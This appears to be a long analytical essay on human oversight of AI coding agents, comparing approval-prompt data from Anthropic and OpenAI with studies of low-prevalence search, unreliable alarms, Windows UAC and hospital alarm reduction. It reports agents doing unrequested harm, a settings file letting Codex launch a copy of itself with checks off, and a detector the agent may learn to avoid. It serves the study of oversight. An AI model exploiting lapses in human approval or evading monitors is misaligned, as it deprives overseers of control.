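Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when every action needed their approval, while Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways. Yan described the actions in plain language, and problems were more common in Yan's experiment, appearing in 7 of the 18 prompts, compared with just one prompt in a session that could run past 50 in Anthropic's.

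Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first demonstrated it in visual search in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 breast X-rays with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The extra cases raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer.

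The laboratory readers missed 12% of the cancers, while the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed, so many of those misses were not due to faint images. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and that this would have reduced their misses.

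*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The size of this shift in threshold is uncertain because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that unimpressive results went unpublished.

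Under the threshold rule, a lower base rate justifies a higher threshold, so the extra misses are not necessarily errors of judgment. In the hospital study, false positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If 3 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, the clinic's stricter threshold would miss about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women and spare about 70 women needless follow-up. The stricter threshold is better only if a missed cancer is less than about 130 times as bad as a needless follow-up. This figure is rough because the difference in false positives could have been due to chance, but many patients would surely put the ratio higher.

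People who approve an agent's actions may raise their thresholds in the same way, without anyone deciding they should. Caruso and colleagues found the shift was larger when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets similar reassurance each time an approved command causes no visible trouble. A more careful agent could therefore make the person watching it less likely to catch its occasional dangerous actions.

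This is a better argument for fewer prompts than tiredness is, provided that the remaining prompts are more likely to concern real dangers. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who checks 100,000 actions would see 100 dangerous ones and, at the 30% miss rate from the visual search experiment, catch 70. If Anthropic's two-stage reviewer passed on only the actions it flagged, the person would see about 480, of which 83 were dangerous, and at the 7% miss rate would catch 77. The person would check over 99% fewer actions and catch slightly more of the dangerous ones. The calculation favors the reviewer, because the 7% miss rate was measured with targets present 50% of the time, while only 17% of the flagged actions would be dangerous. Approving commands is also a different task from searching images.

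Averages can also hide how often people miss the rarest dangers. In a game that simulates airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, someone who reliably spots an agent's careless deletions may still overlook its first attempt to upload a password.

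### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports routinely plant fake threats to test how well their screeners detect them. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the machine immediately reports that the threat was fictional. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

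Planted targets may also sustain attention. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among L-like shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and the students received no feedback on them. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had not simply started reporting more targets.

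In a further experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each target depended on how often it was planted. People who mostly saw a planted T got less help in finding an O. The planted trials seem to have worked by making targets appear more common, and feedback did not cause the improvement.

Other attempts to reduce the effect have been less successful. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that these also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

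The case for planting dangers to measure how often people miss them is therefore stronger than the case for planting them to make people miss fewer. An employer could occasionally show programmers an approval prompt for a dangerous command that the system will never run. About 100 planted commands would be enough to estimate a team's miss rate to within ten percentage points. They would have to include leaked secrets and changes to shared systems as well as deletions, because practice with one kind of danger may not help with another. Any score that rewards fewer interruptions would penalize the team for each planted command, even though these are among the few interruptions that can reveal how many dangers people miss.

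### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In the experiments so far, the person had to spot the danger unaided. When a monitor raises an alarm, the person has to decide whether to believe it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If half of the alarms were real, they responded to about half. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

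Matching is usually a poor policy. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, each has the same chance of being real, so the person should check every alarm if that chance is high enough to justify checking, and none otherwise. Someone who answers a random half of the alarms will miss half of the real dangers and waste time on half of the false ones.

Matching would also change the comparison between Anthropic's two reviewer settings if they raised alarms for a person instead of blocking actions. Among 100,000 actions with 100 dangerous ones, the first filter alone would raise about 8,600 alarms, of which 1.1% would be real. A person who matched that rate would answer 1.1% of the alarms and deal with about one real danger. The full system is more lenient and would flag fewer of the dangerous actions, but it would raise only about 480 alarms, of which 17% would be real. The person would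 then answer 17% of the alarms and deal with about 14 dangers.

This example extrapolates well beyond the experiments, in which at least a quarter of the alarms were real. It also assumes that people choose at random which alarms to answer, which few would do if the alarm described the command. But it shows why precision matters so much more when a person has to act on each alarm than when the system blocks commands automatically, since an automated block takes effect whether or not anyone believes the alarm.

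Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the damage done by false alarms and misses. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went outside its safe range in half of the trials, and the students had to report each time it did. Some worked without help, some had a perfect alarm, and the rest had an alarm that was wrong in 32 of 80 trials, giving only false alarms in one group and only misses in another. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

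According to the abstract, false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. Readers can use the study's agreement rates to work out what kind of mistakes the students made.

| | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures reported | 93% | 96% |
| Reports of a failure when there was none, as a share of safe trials | 30% | 18% |

Students who got false alarms still responded to 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% for students whose alarm was perfect. Most of the difference between the two error-prone alarms came from students accepting false alarms, which they did 35% of the time. Students with either error-prone alarm also tracked the target worse than students without an alarm. Tracking looked worse with false alarms than with misses, but that difference could have been due to chance. False alarms drew attention away from the tracking task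 even while the alarm was silent, so they did harm beyond the time spent responding.

Misses did little damage in this experiment because the students were watching the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. A programmer who turns on an automated reviewer in order to stop watching, for example to leave an agent running overnight, has no such protection. The ranking of the two errors therefore applies best to alarms that support an attentive person, and it is little reason for developers to accept more misses from a reviewer that works alone.

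### False alerts in air traffic control

The "cry wolf" effect is the concern that people may stop responding to a monitor that often raises false alarms. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because the work is real and the alerts are often wrong. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may be getting too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low.

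These estimates are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they are a poor test of the cry-wolf effect. A real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, avoided this by using radar tracks to judge which alerts were true. Of the 497 conflict alerts they examined, 47% were false. The cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent, since controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close together.

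This is strong evidence that trained people can work with an alarm that is wrong about half the time, but it doesn't show that false alerts are harmless. Facilities differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, and those differences could hide an effect. Only about 260 of the alerts were true, and a small increase in ignored alerts would be hard to detect among so few.

Controllers also had information that many users of coding agents lack, because they were already following the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. When an alert was false, they only had to glance at a situation they already understood. A programmer who comes back to an approval prompt after an hour away has to work out what the agent has been doing before judging whether the command is safe, and is much more likely to just approve it to save time.

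## Usage records: what people do with approval prompts

Developers' records cover far more approval prompts than any experiment and show that people refuse very few. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company doesn't explain the rise. The agent may have begun to propose better commands, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

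### What a 97% approval rate can show

A perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly everything, because nearly everything an agent does is harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts concern dangerous actions. Someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% refuse 3,000 prompts, at least 2,900 of which concern harmless actions. They might have refused all of the dangerous actions or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same.

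Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. But rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and users can disagree with a plan that contains nothing dangerous. The 39% rate does suggest that users are willing to say no when a question interests them, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve. The testers who approved 86% of planted dangerous commands are much better evidence of that.

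### What programmers say about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, followed by a survey of 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents treat permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
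| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another often approves without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third complained of having to click every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

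These are volunteers describing their own behavior, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible and follows the threshold rule, but it works only if people notice which requests are risky. The results with planted commands suggest that they often don't.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since the user may be tired or facing a deadline. A tool that learned from past approvals would stop asking about commands its user had stopped reading.

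### Standing permissions and sessions without checks

Approval rates cover only the prompts that appear, and many users have stopped some or all of them from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%. The share of users with rules of any kind was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

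If users mostly exempt commands that they always approve, they should refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts. Instead, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users could be paying less attention, although a better agent would also lower the rate.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a system command. That counts both someone who once exempted a harmless command and someone who runs every job unchecked. A more useful figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. The danger of these sessions depends on what the agent can reach. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage. Anthropic has not published how many of the unchecked sessions run in such environments,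 but if most do, they may account for much less than a quarter of the risk.

New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and do so more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may just have grown tired of the prompts.

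Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. They observe that each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do, and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. A log records the click as one approval, even if the resulting permission later lets through a thousand commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off.

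### The 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot

The logs still don't show the reviewer's mistakes when an automated reviewer answers the requests. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and denied 7, and only 3 reached the user. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the type of work and the sandbox settings.

Suppose 10 of the 720 requests were dangerous. The reviewer would have missed three of them if all seven denials were correct and all ten if all seven were needless, and the published counts would be the same in both cases.

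The snapshot also doesn't show what people would have done with the 720 requests. If they had refused 3%, as Claude Code users do, they would have refused about 22, three times as many as the reviewer did. Some of those extra refusals might have prevented harm, or all of them might have blocked harmless commands.

OpenAI could find out more by having an expert review all 713 approvals, which would take about 24 hours at two minutes each. Trębacz and colleagues list what the company tracks in daily use: how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it keeps flagging. They describe all of this as monitoring friction. To find dangerous approvals, OpenAI relies on people and AI systems that deliberately attack the reviewer, but these attacks don't give a miss rate for ordinary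 work.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has tried to count harm in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. An AI model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

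Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison is far more informative than an approval rate, but the gap could arise in several ways without auto mode being safer.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the published rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes did equal harm. Auto mode might well produce more flags without harm, because a dangerous attempt could raise a flag even when the reviewer blocks it.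 The lower rate would then partly reflect protection by the reviewer. But longer sessions might also produce more false flags, which would lower the rate without reducing harm.

The grading could favour auto mode too. A user who wants to delete rows from a live database can click "allow" in manual mode, but in auto mode usually has to ask for the deletion in writing before the reviewer permits it. If the grading model doesn't count the click as a request, it would record the same deletion as unrequested harm only in manual mode. The grading model might also treat vague remarks as consent, as the reviewer tends to, and so overlook some of the reviewer's misses. It would help if people who knew what the users wanted checked the grades, but Anthropic reports no such check.

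Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic's interviews with customers show that some choose based on risk. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code, and checks each review before it goes out.

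This sorting could account for the whole gap. Suppose that, in either mode, 21% of flagged sessions involving live systems end in serious harm and no other sessions do. If 30% of the manual sessions and 11% of the auto mode sessions involve live systems, the harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.3%. Sorting could also make auto mode look worse than it is, because people who keep manual approval may be more careful and auto mode sessions may include longer jobs with more chances to go wrong.

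The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people practise it, especially when combined with the experiment with planted commands. It doesn't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Anthropic could get a better estimate from its change of default on August 14, 2026. That change moved users who had never chosen a mode to auto mode, so comparing their sessions before and after it would remove most of the effect of users choosing their own mode, although the analysis would have to account for any change in the AI model. The published comparison also leaves out sessions with permissions bypassed, where a reviewer has the most room to improve safety.

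### Fewer interruptions as a sign of success

Developers often present fewer interruptions as a benefit in itself. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but a reviewer that approved everything would score even better on this measure.

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This figure comes closer to measuring a real benefit because it counts finished work. But programmers who adopted auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of the agent, and the count leaves out any harm the agent did along the way and the later work of fixing its mistakes. If auto mode caused even part of the difference, prompts hold up work for far longer than the seconds it takes to click on them, which is a good reason to set C_F, the cost of a needless stop, higher.

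A trial at Meta avoided self-selection by users. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that watches a coding agent and sends it corrections when it ignores instructions, gets stuck in loops or misuses its tools. For 15 days, half of the live traffic had the system and half did not. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The paper calls the number of interventions per session "a direct measure of human oversight required".

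In this case, fewer interventions may well mean the agent needed less correcting. The engineers couldn't see the corrections, so they are unlikely to have watched less because they trusted a safety feature. In a separate comparison, the system's detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when the system only monitored the agent and 15.1% when it also sent corrections. Because the detector also triggered the corrections, part of this drop may come from the agent learning to avoid what the detector recognises.

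The count is a flawed measure of how much oversight an agent requires, though, because an engineer who overlooks an agent's mistake doesn't step in, which improves the score. Using classifiers on an earlier sample of 42,920 sessions, Meta found that the agent had made unrequested changes in 6.6% of them. The trial's reported results don't cover whether such changes became rarer.

The score also penalises useful questions. When an agent drifts from its instructions, a correction can make it stop and ask the user how to proceed. Nanda and colleagues describe the resulting extra turns as "not ideal", but accept that the interventions were justified.

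### Microsoft's experience with Windows prompts

Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system introduced User Account Control, which asked for approval before a program could make changes that affected the whole computer. Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, published the company's usage figures in *User Account Control* in October 2008. At least one prompt appeared in 50% of sessions in Vista's first months and in 33% after the first major update, with each session lasting a day at most. People using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of prompts before the update and 91% after it.

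Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit, and had better evidence for this than the approval rate. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember having seen one. With new designs that gave details such as where a file had come from, 83% could explain why the prompt had appeared. Fathi doesn't say how many people took part, but a difference that large suggests that clearer prompts can greatly improve understanding, even if they appear just as often.

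The prompts also put pressure on software makers to stop demanding administrator rights their programs didn't need, a benefit that approval rates can't measure. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that Microsoft refused to give users a list of exempt programs because developers might have added their software to it instead of fixing it. Broad allow-rules for coding agents carry a similar risk, because they remove the annoyance that might lead someone to set up a proper sandbox.

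Microsoft made Windows 7 prompt users less often by default. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the new default setting, which showed a prompt when other programs tried to change the computer but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. The company also advertised the reduction, according to the headline of Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

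Microsoft had tested the strict and quieter settings on separate groups of users. DeVaan writes in *Update on UAC* that a "key metric" was whether a session had more than two prompts, the point at which people became irritated. That happened in about 1 session in 7 with the strict setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one. Microsoft also compared how often its security software had removed malware from the two groups' computers and found no meaningful difference. Microsoft was right to measure harm as well as irritation, but DeVaan gives neither the number of people nor the number of infections, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference. It also could not count malware that the software failed to recognise.

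Critics also found that, under the new default, a program already running on the computer could turn User Account Control off without triggering a prompt. DeVaan at first replied that this was not a vulnerability, because malicious software would have to get onto the computer first. One reader answered that people change the setting so rarely that an extra prompt would hardly affect the target of two per session. Within days, Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that any change to the setting would require confirmation. A count of prompts gives this one the same weight as any other, although without it a program could turn off all the others.

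The argument resumed after Windows 7 went on sale, when a researcher at the security company Sophos ran ten malware samples under the default setting with no antivirus software. Two did not work on Windows 7, seven ran without a prompt and one triggered a prompt (Prince, 2009, *Windows 7 UAC Is Ineffective Security Solution for Malware, Sophos Says*). Microsoft objected that the test had bypassed the defences that normally keep malware off a computer (Prince, 2009, *Microsoft Defends Windows 7 Security After Sophos Test*).

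Sophos also did not run the samples under the strict setting, so the test doesn't show how many more that setting would have caught than the quieter default. Russinovich maintained that malware could get around either setting and do most of its damage without administrator rights. If he was right, the strict setting might have caught few of the seven, and Microsoft gave up little security by dropping the extra prompts.

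## Hospital alarm studies: what happened when alarms were reduced

Hospitals have been trying to cut needless alarms for more than a decade, and their records of deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care can show how patients fared afterwards.

### How a bedside monitor decides to sound

A bedside monitor tracks readings such as heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) explain in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* that the monitor raises an alarm when a reading stays above or below a set limit for a few seconds. A longer delay prevents alarms for brief dips, such as those that occur when the patient moves. The monitor also checks the electrical trace of the heartbeat for dangerous rhythms and reports technical faults such as a loose electrode. Some alarms only display a message on the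 screen. The most serious ones sound until someone silences them, and a patient brushing their teeth can set one off.

Monitor manufacturers deliberately choose settings that produce many false alarms, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. This is probably because people can blame a manufacturer if its monitor misses a cardiac arrest, while hospital staff have to deal with the false alarms. Developers of coding agents are instead under pressure to interrupt users less.

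Hospitals sometimes make alarm settings even stricter than the factory settings. The San Francisco hospital that Drew and colleagues studied set the upper heart-rate limit at 130 beats a minute instead of the factory's 150. It also added sound to several alarms that the factory settings showed only as text.

Some alarms have outlasted the reason for them. In the 1960s doctors believed that extra heartbeats called premature ventricular contractions led to fatal rhythms, so manufacturers built alarms to detect the extra beats. A clinical trial published in 1989 then found that patients who took drugs for abnormal rhythms died more often than those who took a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the extra beats. A quarter of a century later, the San Francisco monitors still flagged them 854,901 times in a month, mostly as silent messages.

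### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in 77 intensive care beds during March 2013. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms were true, by checking all the recorded signals and, where necessary, the patient's medical record. When two of them judged the same alarms independently, they agreed 95% of the time.

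| Alarm | Number reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (run of fast abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (run of abnormal beats at a moderate rate) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
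| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

A single patient accounted for 45% of the reviewed alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The study reviewed only alarms that had sounded, so it measured precision, not how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. They could have missed some, because they stop checking for abnormal rhythms when the signal is too noisy.

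Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders.

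If the monitor waited ten seconds before sounding, the true alarms would fall from 168 to 25, and all 12 life-threatening episodes would still trigger an alarm. Waiting 30 seconds would leave only the alarms for those 12, but staff would learn of each cardiac arrest half a minute late. Drew and colleagues thought a 30-second delay too extreme and favoured ten seconds.

Other false alarms were avoidable without that trade-off. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven available traces, so software that used all seven could have avoided most of them. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because the patient's usual heart rate of 130 to 135 was just above the alarm limit of 130. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150, but nobody did. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should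 detect such repetition and offer to change the limit.

### Deaths in the Joint Commission's database

In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a warning titled *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*. The warning lists 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. It also cites an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention.

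Each of the 98 events could have several causes. Staff had wrongly turned off the alarm in 36, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. The alert calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it.

People often cite these deaths as a reason to reduce alarms, and some of the 36 may well support that, since staff turn off alarms that bother them. But the 30 events with an absent or inadequate system suggest a need for more monitoring, and the 25 inaudible alarms needed to be louder. The Joint Commission warns that hospitals report most such events voluntarily and that the figures cannot show how often they happen. The database also leaves out patients who were saved by an irritating alarm.

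### Whether more alarms make nurses slower

Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to see how they responded to alarms. In the first study, published in 2015, nearly all the alarms on ordinary wards needed no action, as The Hospitalist reported. Nurses also responded more slowly when they had recently had more needless alarms. Alarm fatigue would produce that pattern, but so would a heavy workload, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms probably has more to do. A nurse may also have learned that a particular child's monitor is unreliable. The study could not separate these explanations because it observed ordinary care and did not vary the number of alarms.

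The second study, published in 2017, covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or about 1 in 235. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. Ten minutes would be far too long for a child who had stopped breathing. The nurses seem to have been good at telling which alarms could wait. They also had little choice but to let some wait, since alarms came about 21 times per hour of video, and spending two minutes on each would have taken more than 40 minutes of every hour.

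Despite HealthDay's headline, this larger study found no association between response time and the number of needless alarms a nurse had encountered in the previous two hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster when they were early in the shift, had less than a year's experience, were caring for only one patient, had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention, or heard an alarm for a lethal rhythm. The slower response of experienced nurses could reflect fatigue built up over years, or skill. Either could also explain why experienced Claude Code users approve more of the agent's actions automatically.

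*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that exposure to more alarms has little, if any, effect on how quickly staff confirm urgent ones. The Swedish study analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. Each extra 128 alarms per hour was associated with a one-second delay in confirming high-severity alarms, while just 4.8 extra alarms per hour were associated with the same delay for low-severity ones.

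The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If those relationships held, doubling that rate would add about a second to the response time for a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds for a low-severity one, so staff would mostly be delaying what mattered least. However, confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone looked at the patient, and the median response time can be short even if a few urgent alarms went unanswered for a long time.

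### Fewer, more insistent alarms in Boston

In 2014, Whalen and colleagues described one of the best-known alarm reductions, which Boston Medical Center made on a ward where patients wore portable heart monitors. Most of the noise came from warnings about slow, fast or out-of-limit heart rates. These warnings stopped without anyone intervening when the heart rate returned to normal, then sounded again at the next brief change.

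The hospital removed the self-resetting warnings for these heart-rate alarms and upgraded them to "crisis" alarms, which require a nurse to look at and act on each one. It also widened the heart-rate limits to values that nurses considered worth acting on. Audible alarms on the ward fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

The upgrade probably accounted for much of the reduction in alarms, although it is easy to overlook in a count of them. Nurses can wait out a warning that stops by itself, but an alarm that keeps sounding gives them a reason to correct the limit or fix the electrode, which prevents the next alarm.

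Drew and colleagues disagreed with one of the Boston ward's upgrades, which gave crisis status to accelerated ventricular rhythm so that nurses would see it whenever it occurred. In San Francisco, 95% of those alarms were false, none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and guidelines recommend no treatment even when the rhythm is real. Drew's hospital instead made the alarm a silent message, which it expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

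When Boston extended its programme to 310 monitored beds, alarms fell by 60% across the hospital, according to ECRI's *HD Achievement Award Boston Medical*. That is still a large reduction, but it is smaller than the pilot ward's, which suggests that the pilot ward had more noise to remove or more enthusiastic staff. The hospital's head of clinical engineering says in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff responded better once the remaining alarms were all worth acting on. This was the impression of someone who helped run the programme, and response times measured before and after would have been more useful.

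Whalen and colleagues did track harm. They reported no adverse events related to missed cardiac monitoring events, and that "code blue" emergency calls, mostly for cardiac arrest, fell by half. But a single ward has few such calls, so the number could halve by chance. The pilot also had no comparison ward to show whether calls were falling elsewhere in the hospital.

### What "no adverse events" can rule out

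A report of no harm is reassuring only if the hospital treated enough patients for harm to show up. If each patient has a probability p of suffering a particular harm, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons.

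Suppose a ward treats 500 patients after reducing its alarms and none is harmed by a missed alarm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the hospital would need to treat about 6,000 patients with no such harm.

With this few patients, even a dangerous change can look safe. In San Francisco, 6 of the 461 intensive care patients (1.3%) had a life-threatening run of ventricular tachycardia. Suppose that 5 of the 500 patients on the ward have such an episode, and that the new settings miss 20% of episodes. The new settings would still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the ward would then report that it had cut alarms safely.

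The calculation also assumes that staff would recognise the harm. If a patient dies at night and no alarm sounded, they may attribute the death to the illness. Counting all deaths and cardiac arrests avoids having to judge the cause, but most of them have nothing to do with alarms, so the hospital needs many more patients to detect a difference.

### Quiet monitors at Dartmouth

A 36-bed surgical ward at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire had no monitors, and nurses checked vital signs only every four or eight hours. Many of the patients were taking opioid painkillers after joint replacements, and opioids can slow breathing dangerously. The hospital then put a sensor on each patient that measured blood oxygen and pulse and paged the nurse when a reading crossed a limit.

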